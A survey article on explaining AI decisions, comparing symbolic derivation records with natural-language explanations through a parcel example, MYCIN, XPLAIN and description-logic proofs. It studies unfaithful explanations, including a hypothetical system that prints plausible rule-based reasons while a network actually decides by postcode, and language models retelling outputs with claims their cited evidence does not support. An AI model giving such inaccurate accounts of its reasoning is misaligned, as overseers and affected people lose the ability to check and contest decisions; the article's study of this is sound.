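# Natural-language explanations and symbolic derivation records as ways to explain AI reasoning

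## What an explanation of an AI decision must do, and the forms it can take

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of how or why a system arrived at a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a refused loan, a delivery route, or the answer to a math problem. Explainable AI is the field that studies these explanations. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with specialists' if-then rules, and it grew again when neural networks, which contain no such rules, replaced expert systems for much of their work.

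An explanation can take two quite different forms. A derivation record is a structured list or tree of the inference steps a system took, in which each step names its premises, rule and conclusion. A natural-language explanation gives the reasons in ordinary sentences, whether a template, a language model or a person produces them. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe how the people drafting a standard on transparency for robots and other autonomous systems disagreed about whether the record is enough or needs an explanation in sentences as well. A bare log might be enough. Adding context makes a log easier to use, but that context is an interpretation generated by the system itself, so it can introduce new bias and error.

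One position is that the derivation record is itself the explanation. Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, built a mathematics system on this idea. A small program for each type of problem computes the answer and lists the steps it took, each with the action, the identity that justifies it and the resulting state. A separate component then turns the list into prose. It contains no language model and has no access to the problem, so it cannot add a step. One problem asks in how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three named people are neighbours. The system seats the other four in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves four gaps, places the three in different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, and multiplies to get 144. Those steps are all of the mathematics, and the prose only displays them. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) takes a similar position on programs that judge whether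 one sentence follows from another, and the fullest explanation it proposes is the complete proof tree.

The opposing view is that a record explains nothing without language if nobody can read it or if it omits the reasons behind its rules. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) distinguish between "How did the model arrive at this output?" and "Why does this make sense?", and argue that people who must act on a recommendation need an answer to the second question. Their evidence includes interviews with six home-care nursing staff in Germany. None said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works; they wanted something that sounded like advice from a colleague. This is a small sample from one line of work, and an engineer looking for a fault might well have answered differently.

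### A parcel on hold

Take an invented shipping program with three rules. Rule A: a parcel that contains a lithium battery counts as dangerous goods. Rule B: dangerous goods that travel by air need a safety certificate. Rule C: if a parcel needs a certificate and none is on file, hold it. Parcel 417 arrives, and the program produces this derivation record:

```
1. contains(parcel417, lithium_battery)     input
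2. travels_by(parcel417, air)               input
3. not on_file(certificate, parcel417)      input
4. dangerous_goods(parcel417)               rule A, from 1
5. needs_certificate(parcel417)             rule B, from 4 and 2
6. hold(parcel417)                          rule C, from 5 and 3
```

Turning such a record into sentences is verbalisation. Fixed templates can do it:

> The program holds parcel 417 under rule C because the parcel needs a certificate and there is no evidence that one is on file. The parcel needs a certificate under rule B because it counts as dangerous goods and travels by air. It counts as dangerous goods under rule A because it contains a lithium battery.

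These three sentences are ugly, but they keep all the information in the six lines, which a simple program could rebuild from them. Working systems produce this kind of text. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, present s(CASP), a reasoner that works backwards from a query through the rules that could support it. Its templates replace the symbol between a conclusion and its conditions with "because", a comma with "and", and a negation with "there is no evidence that". They tried it on a heart-failure adviser whose rules fill nearly 80 pages, and it justified recommending one drug by citing the stage of the patient's disease, a heart measurement of 0.35 and the lack of any evidence of danger. The grammar in *Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language* (2018) translates in both directions,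 so a user can write rules in restricted English, edit the resulting symbols and get English back.

The quality of a template still depends on the person who writes it. For the symbol `pregnancy`, Arias and colleagues supplied the phrase "the patient is pregnant or planning to get pregnant", which covers more people than the symbol's name suggests. If a phrase like that is wrong, every text that uses it repeats the mistake, but this consistency makes the mistake easy to find and fix.

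Free text has no such fixed link to the symbols. A clerk or a language model might write to the sender of parcel 417:

> We are holding your parcel because it contains a lithium battery and we have no safety certificate for it.

Most people would prefer to receive this version, but it doesn't mention the flight. The sender therefore has no way of knowing that they could free the parcel today by switching it to road transport.

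### Four qualities of an explanation

Accuracy of retelling is how far a verbalisation matches the content of the derivation record. The template text matches it completely. The letter is accurate as a partial list, since both of its reasons appear in the record, but many senders will read it as a rule that parcels with lithium batteries need certificates, and the program has no such rule. Meske and colleagues draw a usable distinction between incompleteness and misrepresentation. Leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete, which is acceptable as long as what remains still holds, whereas giving a reason the system does not support is misrepresentation. A letter that blamed an incomplete address would misrepresent the decision, and the letter about the battery avoids doing so only if the reader takes "because" to mean "partly because".

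Language models sometimes stray from the records they retell, although the extent is hard to measure. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, had three models explain the output of a program that selects credit cards for a given spending pattern. A checker tested whether the evidence cited for each claim existed, whether the claim's names and numbers came from the program's output, and whether the evidence was the right type for the claim. Before any repair, 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, failed, as did 47.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates do not measure how often the prose would mislead a reader. The checker treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers, and it inspected only the citations that the model declared alongside its sentences, so it could miss a false figure in the prose itself. Sonnet made no number errors on its first attempt, and nearly all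 its failures were claims that cited the wrong type of evidence.

An explanation is complete to the extent that it includes what the decision depended on. Readers don't always want all of it, and *Explainable agency* (2024) offers a test for what can be left out. Its system takes the trace of a proof and produces layers of text, each with fewer inferences, premises or intermediate conclusions than the one before. If the full graph of the reasoning, G, entails the conclusion c, then the simplified graph G′ must entail it too: G ⊨ c and G′ ⊨ c. In the parcel example, line 4 can be removed because anyone who knows that lithium batteries count as dangerous goods can still derive the hold. The letter fails the test because it omits line 2, without which rule B does not apply and the hold cannot be derived.

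The six lines do not explain why batteries on aircraft need a certificate. A damaged cell can overheat and burn, and a crew in the air has few ways to fight the fire. This is the rule rationale, the reason a rule is a good one. The program did not use it, so the record is a complete account of what the program did even though the rationale is missing. Template text does not supply the rationale either, since templates add nothing to the symbols. The case for natural-language explanations therefore combines two complaints with different remedies. Templates make the notation readable, but somebody has to supply the missing reasons, and a database field would hold them as well as a paragraph would. A language model could correctly mention the fire risk from its general knowledge, but a reader would have to consult a source on aviation safety to confirm it, because the program's record contains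 nothing about fire.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the computation that actually produced the decision. It is easy to confuse with how accurately an explanation retells a program's recorded steps. Suppose the shipping company hands its decisions to a neural network trained on past holds, but keeps the old rule program running to print the reasons. The network holds parcel 417 because of the sender's postcode. The old program prints the same six lines as before, every step sound, and the templates turn them into the same three sentences. Those sentences retell the six lines perfectly, but they are unfaithful as an explanation because the network held the parcel for a different reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still fail to capture the computation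 that influenced the output.

Comprehensibility is how well a given reader can use the explanation. Muggleton and colleagues defined it operationally in 2018, as summarised in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020). By their definition, the comprehensibility of a set of rules for a given population is the mean accuracy with which people from that population apply the rules to new cases after studying them briefly and without looking at them again. One could test this by asking readers whether the program would hold parcel 418, which contains a lithium battery, has no certificate and travels by lorry. The program lets it through. Someone who has seen only the letter will probably say the parcel would be held, and someone who cannot read the notation may do no better with the record. A satisfaction survey could easily miss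 this, since the letter is the most pleasant of the three to read. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) lists as an open problem whether readers can reliably estimate how much an explanation helps them catch mistakes.

Reiter also gives an example in which the explanation that is easier to understand is less accurate. A statistical model estimates a man's risk of lung cancer within six years at 6%. The most accurate explanation lists the inputs (67 years old, a pack a day for 50 years, no family history and so on) and then the result. Reiter expects people to better understand a sentence that says the man is at risk because he smokes, "even though" he has no family history. That sentence is less accurate because the model does not sort its inputs into good and bad signs. Reiter bases his expectation on general findings about how people think, not on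 an experiment comparing the two texts.

### Where the record comes from

When a system reasons by explicit rules, its derivation record consists of the steps it computed. Lines 4 to 6 are the steps the shipping program carried out, so a faithful explanation requires little more than printing them. Arias and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 15% for producing justifications. Faithfulness is guaranteed only for the part of the system that follows rules. In Bruno's system, a language model first transcribes the problem into a fixed format, reducing the seating puzzle to two integers. If the model copied one of them wrongly, the record would still show every later step faithfully, but those steps would solve a different puzzle.

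A neural network has no comparable record to print. It passes numbers through layers of arithmetic, and the steps have no premises or named rules. Either researchers extract a record from the network's internals, or the model writes text about its own reasoning, as language models do in a chain of thought, the text between the question and the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) favour steps that a model outputs as text, symbols or logs of the tools it used, because internal states are hard to interpret and outsiders often have no access to them. They do not assume that such steps are faithful, and suggest altering a step that ought to matter to see whether the answer changes. They also distinguish faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps themselves are correct. In the postcode case, the six steps were valid but not faithful, because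 they had no part in the decision.

Even the measurement of faithfulness becomes contentious with networks. Two common tests apply to explanations that pick out the important words in an input. Write s(x) for the network's score in favour of its decision on the full input x, and R for the chosen words. Then

- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a low value is good, because the chosen words nearly suffice;
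- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a high value is good, because the network needed them.

Suppose the form for parcel 417 includes the words "lithium battery", "power bank" and "air freight", and the shipping network gives these invented scores for "hold":

| Input to the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole form | 0.90 |
| Only "lithium battery" | 0.80 |
| Everything except "lithium battery" | 0.88 |
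| Only "air freight" | 0.30 |
| Everything except "air freight" | 0.82 |

"Lithium battery" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency (0.10 against 0.60), but "air freight" is more faithful by comprehensiveness (0.08 against 0.02), because "power bank" can substitute for "lithium battery" while nothing can substitute for "air freight". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures. They conclude that anyone choosing a measure must justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. A claim that an explanation of a network is "faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

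### Who reads the explanation, and for what

Published lists of the audiences for AI explanations differ in detail. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a list that ranges from model developers to regulators, while *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) starts from legal requirements and includes the human operator who supervises a system. Most published lists omit programs that take explanations as input.

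| Reader | Task | A question about parcel 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and repair faults | Did rule B apply to the right premises? |
| Auditor | Check compliance with law and policy | Do the same rules apply to every sender? |
| Domain expert | Judge whether the reasoning is sound in the field | Does this type of battery really need a certificate? |
| Operator | Accept or override the output | Can the parcel go on tonight's plane? |
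| Person affected | Understand, correct or contest the decision | What would get the parcel moving? |
| Checking program | Verify each step mechanically | Does line 5 follow from lines 2 and 4 by rule B? |

Developers need prose least. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (2020) describes xclingo, a tool that can trace every rule application, which helps with debugging, or only the steps a programmer has marked to be shown, which suits explanation better. Auditors also tend to want formal explanations, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this demand can conflict with end users' desire for simplicity. The P7001 draft sets separate requirements for users and accident investigators. For users, one level of transparency is a button or command that produces a displayed or spoken answer to "why did you just do that?" For accident investigators, the higher levels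 require a log of the robot's main decisions with the reasons for each, and then tools to visualise the log.

Sentences alone may not help domain experts. Reiter recalls showing a professor of ecology some explanations from a program that classified leaves. The professor struggled with several of them because they relied on features he did not normally use to tell leaves apart, and better wording would not have fixed that.

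Free text is most appealing, and most dangerous, when the readers are operators or people affected by the decision. Readers prefer explanations from a language model to raw tables of figures, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) infers from this that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table. The sender of parcel 417, for example, is unlikely to question a clear and polite letter, even if its explanation is wrong.

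Unlike a human reader, a checking program does not benefit from fluent prose, and it rejects gaps that a person would fill in without noticing. Bruno also exports derivations as theorems in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Of the 4,780 problems that the system answered correctly on a standard test set, 3,142 came with a theorem, and all of those theorems passed. In an earlier check, seven theorems failed. Two of them were false statements attached to correct answers, so a person who looked only at the answers would have had no reason to suspect them.

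## How MYCIN explained itself by printing its rules in English

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which organisms were the likely cause of an infection and which drugs to give. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s from if-then rules they collected from medical experts. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) traces the practice of explaining a conclusion by its reasoning steps back to MYCIN, and notes that many commercial systems still offered minor variations on its method.

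MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group realised that the same rule in English would give a doctor at least part of the reason for the program's question, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and made the program keep a record of each consultation so that both commands could explain more than the current rule. Almost ten years later, a survey of 200 physicians confirmed the group's intuition about doctors, finding that good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program.

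### Working backwards from a diagnosis

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, the method that s(CASP) uses on its heart-failure rules. It started with a question, such as the identity of an organism in a blood sample, and searched for rules whose conclusions could help answer it. Any condition of those rules that was not yet established became a new question, which MYCIN answered by applying further rules or asking the doctor. Every chain of rules therefore ended in something the doctor had typed in.

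Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the record that MYCIN built along the way, which they call the history tree. Each node is a goal, and it holds the question the program asked or the rules it tried. Part of one tree looks like this in simplified form:

```
identity of organism 1       question 7; rule 009 failed, rule 003 succeeded
    gram stain               question 11
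    category                 rule 037 succeeded
        hospital-acquired    question 15
```

The tree includes the rules that failed and why they failed, unlike the six lines about parcel 417. This let MYCIN explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which would not have been possible with only a list of successful steps. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have identified streptococcus, Rule 033, and reported that its second condition, that the organism is a coccus (a round bacterium), was false. When the doctor asked about that condition, the program replied that the organism was definitely a rod.

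MYCIN produced its English from templates. Every rule was built from a library of 60 primitives, each of which had a template with blanks. The condition `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, for example, came out as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The primitive `CONCLUDE` had five slots: the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the rule's conditions, and a certainty factor, which is the strength of belief the conclusion would deserve if the conditions were definitely true. In Rule 009 the value was Neisseria and the factor was 800, which the template printed as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". Nobody had to write any English for a new rule as long as it used the existing primitives. MYCIN could also use the templates to search its rules. To list every rule that could identify Neisseria, it looked for that name in the value slot.

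Scott and colleagues write that printing the rules is enough if the information in them adequately shows why the program acted as it did. Most of the later problems came from rules that did not meet this condition.

### A question about a hospital infection

One published consultation shows both commands in use. At question 15 MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. Because "why" can mean several things and MYCIN's designers wanted to avoid elaborate language processing, the program first prints its interpretation of the question. It then goes one level up the tree and replies that the doctor's answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It also prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative,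 meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is where the patient caught the infection. If that was outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, and weak evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The doctor types WHY again, and the program goes up another level. It now prints Rule 003, because it needs the category to identify the organism. The blood culture came from a sterile source, so if the organism matches some member of its category on "air conformation", there is strong evidence (.9) for that identity. "Air conformation" is the programmers' own term, which the template can only copy.

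The HOW command goes down the tree instead. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the doctor then asks how it established the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. A doctor who had entered the wrong stain could find the mistake this way in two or three commands.

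MYCIN's explanations were hard to fault as an account of what the program did, because each printed rule was the rule in use, and each condition led to another rule or to the doctor's own answer. But an explanation usually covered a single rule, so the doctor had to assemble the argument from pieces. Doctors could add a number to WHY to get a summary over several levels of reasoning, but Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that users seldom did.

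The certainty factors were harder to follow than the rules. Elsaesser (2013), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, points out that most expert systems do not explain how a rule changes the certainty of a conclusion. One MYCIN answer about *E. coli* lists cumulative certainties of .47, .55 and .74 beside three rules, along with the doctor's own estimate of .3, but omits the arithmetic that connects these numbers.

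### What medical students could not learn from the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation facility, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He expected the engineering to be simple, because the rules already contained the experts' knowledge and could already be printed in English. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, describes his surprise at how little the facility could do for a student.

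When a user asked "why", MYCIN translated this into a narrow question about which rule needed the requested fact and what that rule drew a conclusion about. But a student is more likely to want to know why anyone should believe the rule, or why the program is asking about this now. Davis noted in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer such questions.

Clancey's plainest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. The English version is clear, but a student who reads it still doesn't learn what is wrong with the drug. Tetracycline binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. This rationale for the rule appears nowhere in MYCIN. A better translator could have made the sentence more graceful, but it could not have supplied the reason, because the rule contains only an age and a drug.

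The missing rationale matters in practice because a doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent discoloured teeth also knows to break it when the infection might kill the child. Someone who knows only the rule can either follow it or ignore it. Clancey also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to encounter the organism, but unusual winds had carried it to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

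Clancey doubts that the experts reasoned through these steps and the rule authors simply failed to write them down. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they consciously used. Experts have no need to go through the intermediate steps because they are the same from one patient to the next. This complicates the demand for rationales, since a record that included the chemistry of tetracycline would describe neither the program's reasoning nor, in many cases, the expert's.

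Nor is there a natural place for a rationale to stop. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → binding of the drug in growing bones → discoloured teeth → undesirable change to the body → don't give the drug

Each arrow can be explained in more detail, and explaining the first soon leads into the theory of chemical bonding. Most readers are satisfied when the chain reaches blackened teeth because, according to Clancey, they already regard blackened teeth as harm. Where to stop therefore depends on the reader. Even a false explanation can be a useful memory aid. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, an account biologists have discredited. It helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis.

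#### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's most detailed case is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It suggests *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and only circumstantial evidence is available. In a published consultation, MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. Asking WHY three times in a row leads through Rule 343 (a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed) and Rule 395 (a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids) to Rule 543. The chain is correct, but MYCIN contains no explanation of why steroids should point to *E. coli*.

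Clancey sorts the missing knowledge into three layers around the rule:

| Layer | What it contains for Rule 543 |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that widen the range of diagnoses worth considering |
| Structure | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and in bacterial meningitis such patients tend to have unusual organisms |
| The rule itself | If the patient takes steroids, suspect this group of bacteria |
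| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Support is the rationale for a rule. Strategy is the plan for choosing which question to ask next. Structure is the classification of diseases and risk factors that makes it possible to apply a general plan to a particular case.

The lack of strategy was most awkward when a student asked about the order of MYCIN's questions. The program asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried the rules in numerical order, and alcoholism appears in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543. The numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. "Because 535 is lower than 543" would have been a completely faithful answer, but it would have misled a student who took it for medical advice. Elsewhere the order was deliberate. Rule 543 listed meningitis before bacterial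 infection in its conditions so that the program would settle the broader diagnosis first, but the program could not distinguish a deliberate order from an accidental one.

Translating a rule into English could also make a nonmedical condition look medical. Rule 535 requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition has nothing to do with meningitis. The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the condition so that the program wouldn't ask about alcoholism when the patient was a child. The printed English lists both conditions in the same numbered format, so a student could reasonably conclude that being an adult is evidence for the diagnosis.

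Clancey tried to supply some of the missing support. He found that a definition or a common-sense fact, such as that male patients are not pregnant, needs little more than a label, while a causal rule needs an account of the process behind it. A demonstration program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. To explain why alcoholism counts as evidence, it stated that the patient may inhale secretions, which carry organisms from the throat to the lungs, and that the patient's defences are weak. Readers still had to know that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel from the lungs in the blood.

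Clancey argues against rewriting the diagnostic rules themselves in terms of such steps. Doctors usually cannot observe how an organism got in and infer it once they have the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish every step first would diagnose badly. He kept the medical rules and reorganised everything around them in a new program, NEOMYCIN, whose strategy consists of explicit general rules, such as pursuing the unusual causes of a disease if there are any. In an example from Southwick, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN can reply that it is rounding out the diagnostic information with her medical history. This took many hours of work with the original rule authors to establish what each rule and condition was for.

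Wallis and Shortliffe chose an approach that took less work, letting a rule's author attach a short written justification to it. They also limited how much detail an explanation gives. In their prototype, each concept has a complexity score, and the user states a level of expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between that level and a ceiling two points higher. It always includes the first and last concepts in the chain, and a high importance score overrides the limits. Their example links an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones through six intermediate concepts. A user at level 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the ceiling by two points and includes bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The program can therefore produce explanations of different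 lengths from one structured record without adding anything to the record.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, William Swartout found the same gap in a program built differently from MYCIN. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. It explained itself by translating its code, or a trace of the code's execution, into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) includes one such printout for a patient with an underactive thyroid. According to the printout, the program added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the condition to a third list. Most of this is bookkeeping that a doctor does without thinking. The printout never directly states that the program is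 about to lower the dose, which is what the doctor would want to know.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and say aloud any questions they had, which he answered himself. The program could have answered the questions about its method, but others asked for reasons. One user wanted to know why the program was recommending a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given that answer, because its programmers had used such knowledge to write the code but the code did not need it to run.

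Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a program write the advisor and keep a record of its decisions. XPLAIN starts with a model of the medical facts, in which arrows stand for causes. Low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to fire on their own, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium has the same effect, and so does digitalis. XPLAIN also has general principles of treatment, each with a goal, a pattern to look for in the model, and a method. One of them goes roughly like this:

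- Goal: anticipate the toxic effects of a drug.
- Pattern: some finding causes a dangerous change, and more of the drug causes the same change.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it as it is.

XPLAIN's automatic programmer searches the model for everything that fits the pattern. It finds low potassium and high calcium, writes a piece of the advisor for each, and places each piece in a tree under the goal it serves. It continues until it reaches operations too simple to need explaining. When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN looks up the goal above that step, the facts that matched the pattern, and the method. It prints that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both promote the same dangerous rhythm, and that it will therefore reduce the dose if potassium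 is low. If the doctor then asks why it needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter and mentions the similarity to potassium. Labels mark the bookkeeping steps so that the explanation can leave them out.

XPLAIN's rationale can more fairly be called part of the derivation than a note that someone attaches to a rule afterwards. The advisor does not use the causal facts when it treats a patient, but the automatic programmer used them to write the line of code that lowers the dose. Without the arrow from low potassium to fibrillation, that line would not exist. XPLAIN therefore keeps a derivation record of the program itself, and its explanations can be faithful to how that program was produced. The causal model must still be taken on trust, because XPLAIN can cite potassium's effect on the heart but has no evidence for it beyond the fact that somebody put it in the model.

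Its English generator is modest, and most of the improvement came from the extra structure behind it. The causal model also shows some medical distinctions that a list of checks hides. The old advisor treated thyroid function and advanced age as increasing sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout came to think this was wrong, because both tend to slow how quickly the body removes the drug instead. The dose may be lowered in either case, but for different reasons.

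### A record with too much in it

*The GIST Behavior Explainer* (Swartout, 1983) concerns Gist, a formal language for specifying what a program should do. Swartout's group already had a tool that translated Gist specifications into English, sentence by sentence, and it proved more useful than they expected. Even people fluent in Gist found errors with it, because the English drew their attention to things they had overlooked in the notation. So a translation can help a reader see what a record contains, even though it adds no information.

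The same approach failed when Swartout wanted to explain how a specification would behave. Another program simulated the specification and recorded everything it found, including proofs. The trace was "much too detailed and low-level" for most people, and translating all of it into English would have been just as tedious. Swartout's explainer instead picked out what a user might find surprising and rearranged the proofs into familiar patterns, such as the elimination of alternatives.

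His example is a machine that sorts parcels with a single switch. At one point, either of two boxes could apparently move. The explainer reports that it must be the first, because otherwise the second would be at the switch in the next step, and the machine may not set a switch that has a box on it. This explanation combines facts from different parts of the trace. For another step, the proof is too complex for the program to summarise, so it prints only the requirement that determined the result, and the reader has to work out the connection. Selecting facts this way makes the text shorter and easier to use but less complete, and what gets left out depends on the program's prediction of what will surprise the reader.

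### Twenty auditors and three kinds of explanation

Clancey and Swartout had good arguments for adding rationales and strategies, but they did not compare the kinds of explanation in a controlled experiment. Ye and Johnson (1995) did so in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification (the rule rationale) and an account of the strategy. Ye and Johnson measured how each changed the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions.

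Southwick illustrates the same three kinds of explanation with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. The trace lists the spluttering the driver reported and the rule that connects spluttering with the filter. The strategic explanation is that there are three engine subsystems to check and the symptoms made the fuel system the best place to start. The rationale is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

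Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and rationales changed their attitudes most. The auditors knew their field and might have been expected to fill in the reason for a bare rule from memory, yet they still responded best when the system supplied it. This suggests that the problem Clancey found is not limited to beginners.

But a change in belief is a limited measure of a good explanation. Ye and Johnson note that auditing judgments have serious consequences and are hard to verify, so a plausible reason for a wrong conclusion could be as persuasive as a reason for a right one. Southwick proposes the stricter test of whether an explanation enables the user to act on a conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations satisfy users without giving them what they would need to challenge the result. The experiment also involved only 20 people and a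 simulated system, which is a small basis for general claims. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) regard the reliance on simulated systems as a limitation of the earlier research as a whole, and note that users' expertise affects which explanations they choose.

Users' ratings can mislead too. In a dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, whether the system gave rationales affected nearly everything that users rated, including ease of use, which the rationales had not changed. People who liked getting reasons apparently liked the whole system better. Doctors using MYCIN had to request explanations by typing WHY. The dissertation also found that users reacted differently to requested explanations than to automatic ones, and that a single extra keystroke may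 be enough to stop someone from looking.

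## Description logic proofs shown as trees and as text

MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, so even a perfect translation left students with questions. Proofs in description logic do contain everything the conclusion logically depends on, but readers can still fail to see why it follows.

In computing, an ontology is a collection of formal statements, called axioms, about the terms of a field and how they relate to each other. SNOMED CT, an ontology of medical terms, has more than 350,000 axioms. Description logic is the family of formal languages behind OWL, the standard ontology language of the web. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms, and some of the results surprise the axioms' writers. In one medical example, the axioms imply that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand. Someone then has to find which axioms led to that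 result.

### One proof in three forms

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-axiom ontology about a class A and a relation r. The ontology is easiest to follow if r is read as "contains".

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A ⊑ ∃r.⊤ | Every A contains something |
| A ⊑ ∀r.(B ⊓ C) | Everything an A contains is both a B and a C |
| C ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both a C and a B |

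It follows that nothing can be an A, or A ⊑ ⊥. Logicians call such a class unsatisfiable. This usually points to a mistake, since few people define a class in order to keep it empty. As a tree, the proof has two steps, each with its premises above the line and its conclusion below:

```
A ⊑ ∃r.⊤    A ⊑ ∀r.(B ⊓ C)
---------------------------
      A ⊑ ∃r.(B ⊓ C)          C ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥
      ----------------------------------
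                   A ⊑ ⊥
```

The same proof in linked sentences might go like this:

> Every A contains something, and everything it contains is both a B and a C. Every A therefore contains something that is both a B and a C. But nothing is both a B and a C, so there are no As.

The tree shows at a glance which premises lead to which conclusion. The text has to present the steps one after another, and in a longer proof it has to repeat a statement that is used again several lines later.

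### Knowing the premises without seeing the argument

Ontology editors usually offer a minimal premise set, which is shorter than a proof. Description logicians call it a "justification". For an ontology O and a conclusion α, it is a set J of axioms from O that entails α (J ⊨ α), while no proper subset of J does. Protégé, a widely used ontology editor, has computed justifications since 2008.

This is often all that a person repairing an ontology needs, because removing any axiom in the set blocks that route to the conclusion, though there may be other routes. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) notes that the number of minimal premise sets can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. Even in a simple description logic, where a program can find one such set quickly, finding one with at most n axioms is NP-complete, so no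 known method is guaranteed to stay fast as ontologies grow.

A minimal premise set can also fail to explain anything. For class A, it consists of all three axioms in the ontology. Each axiom looks reasonable by itself, and the contradiction arises only when they are combined. The second axiom, "Everything an A contains is both a B and a C", is particularly easy to misread. It is true of an A that contains nothing, so the contradiction also depends on the first axiom. A reader who takes "contains only Bs" to imply "contains at least one B" will not see why the first axiom is needed.

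Adding steps to a proof helps only up to a point. A reasoner might insert a step that turns C ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥ into B ⊓ C ⊑ ⊥ so that the symbols match the line above. A checking program may need that step, but it is clutter to a person. A minimal premise set is itself a one-step proof, and Alrabbaa and colleagues accept that it is sometimes the best explanation. The right number of steps depends on which inferences the reader can make unaided.

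### Evee and Evonne

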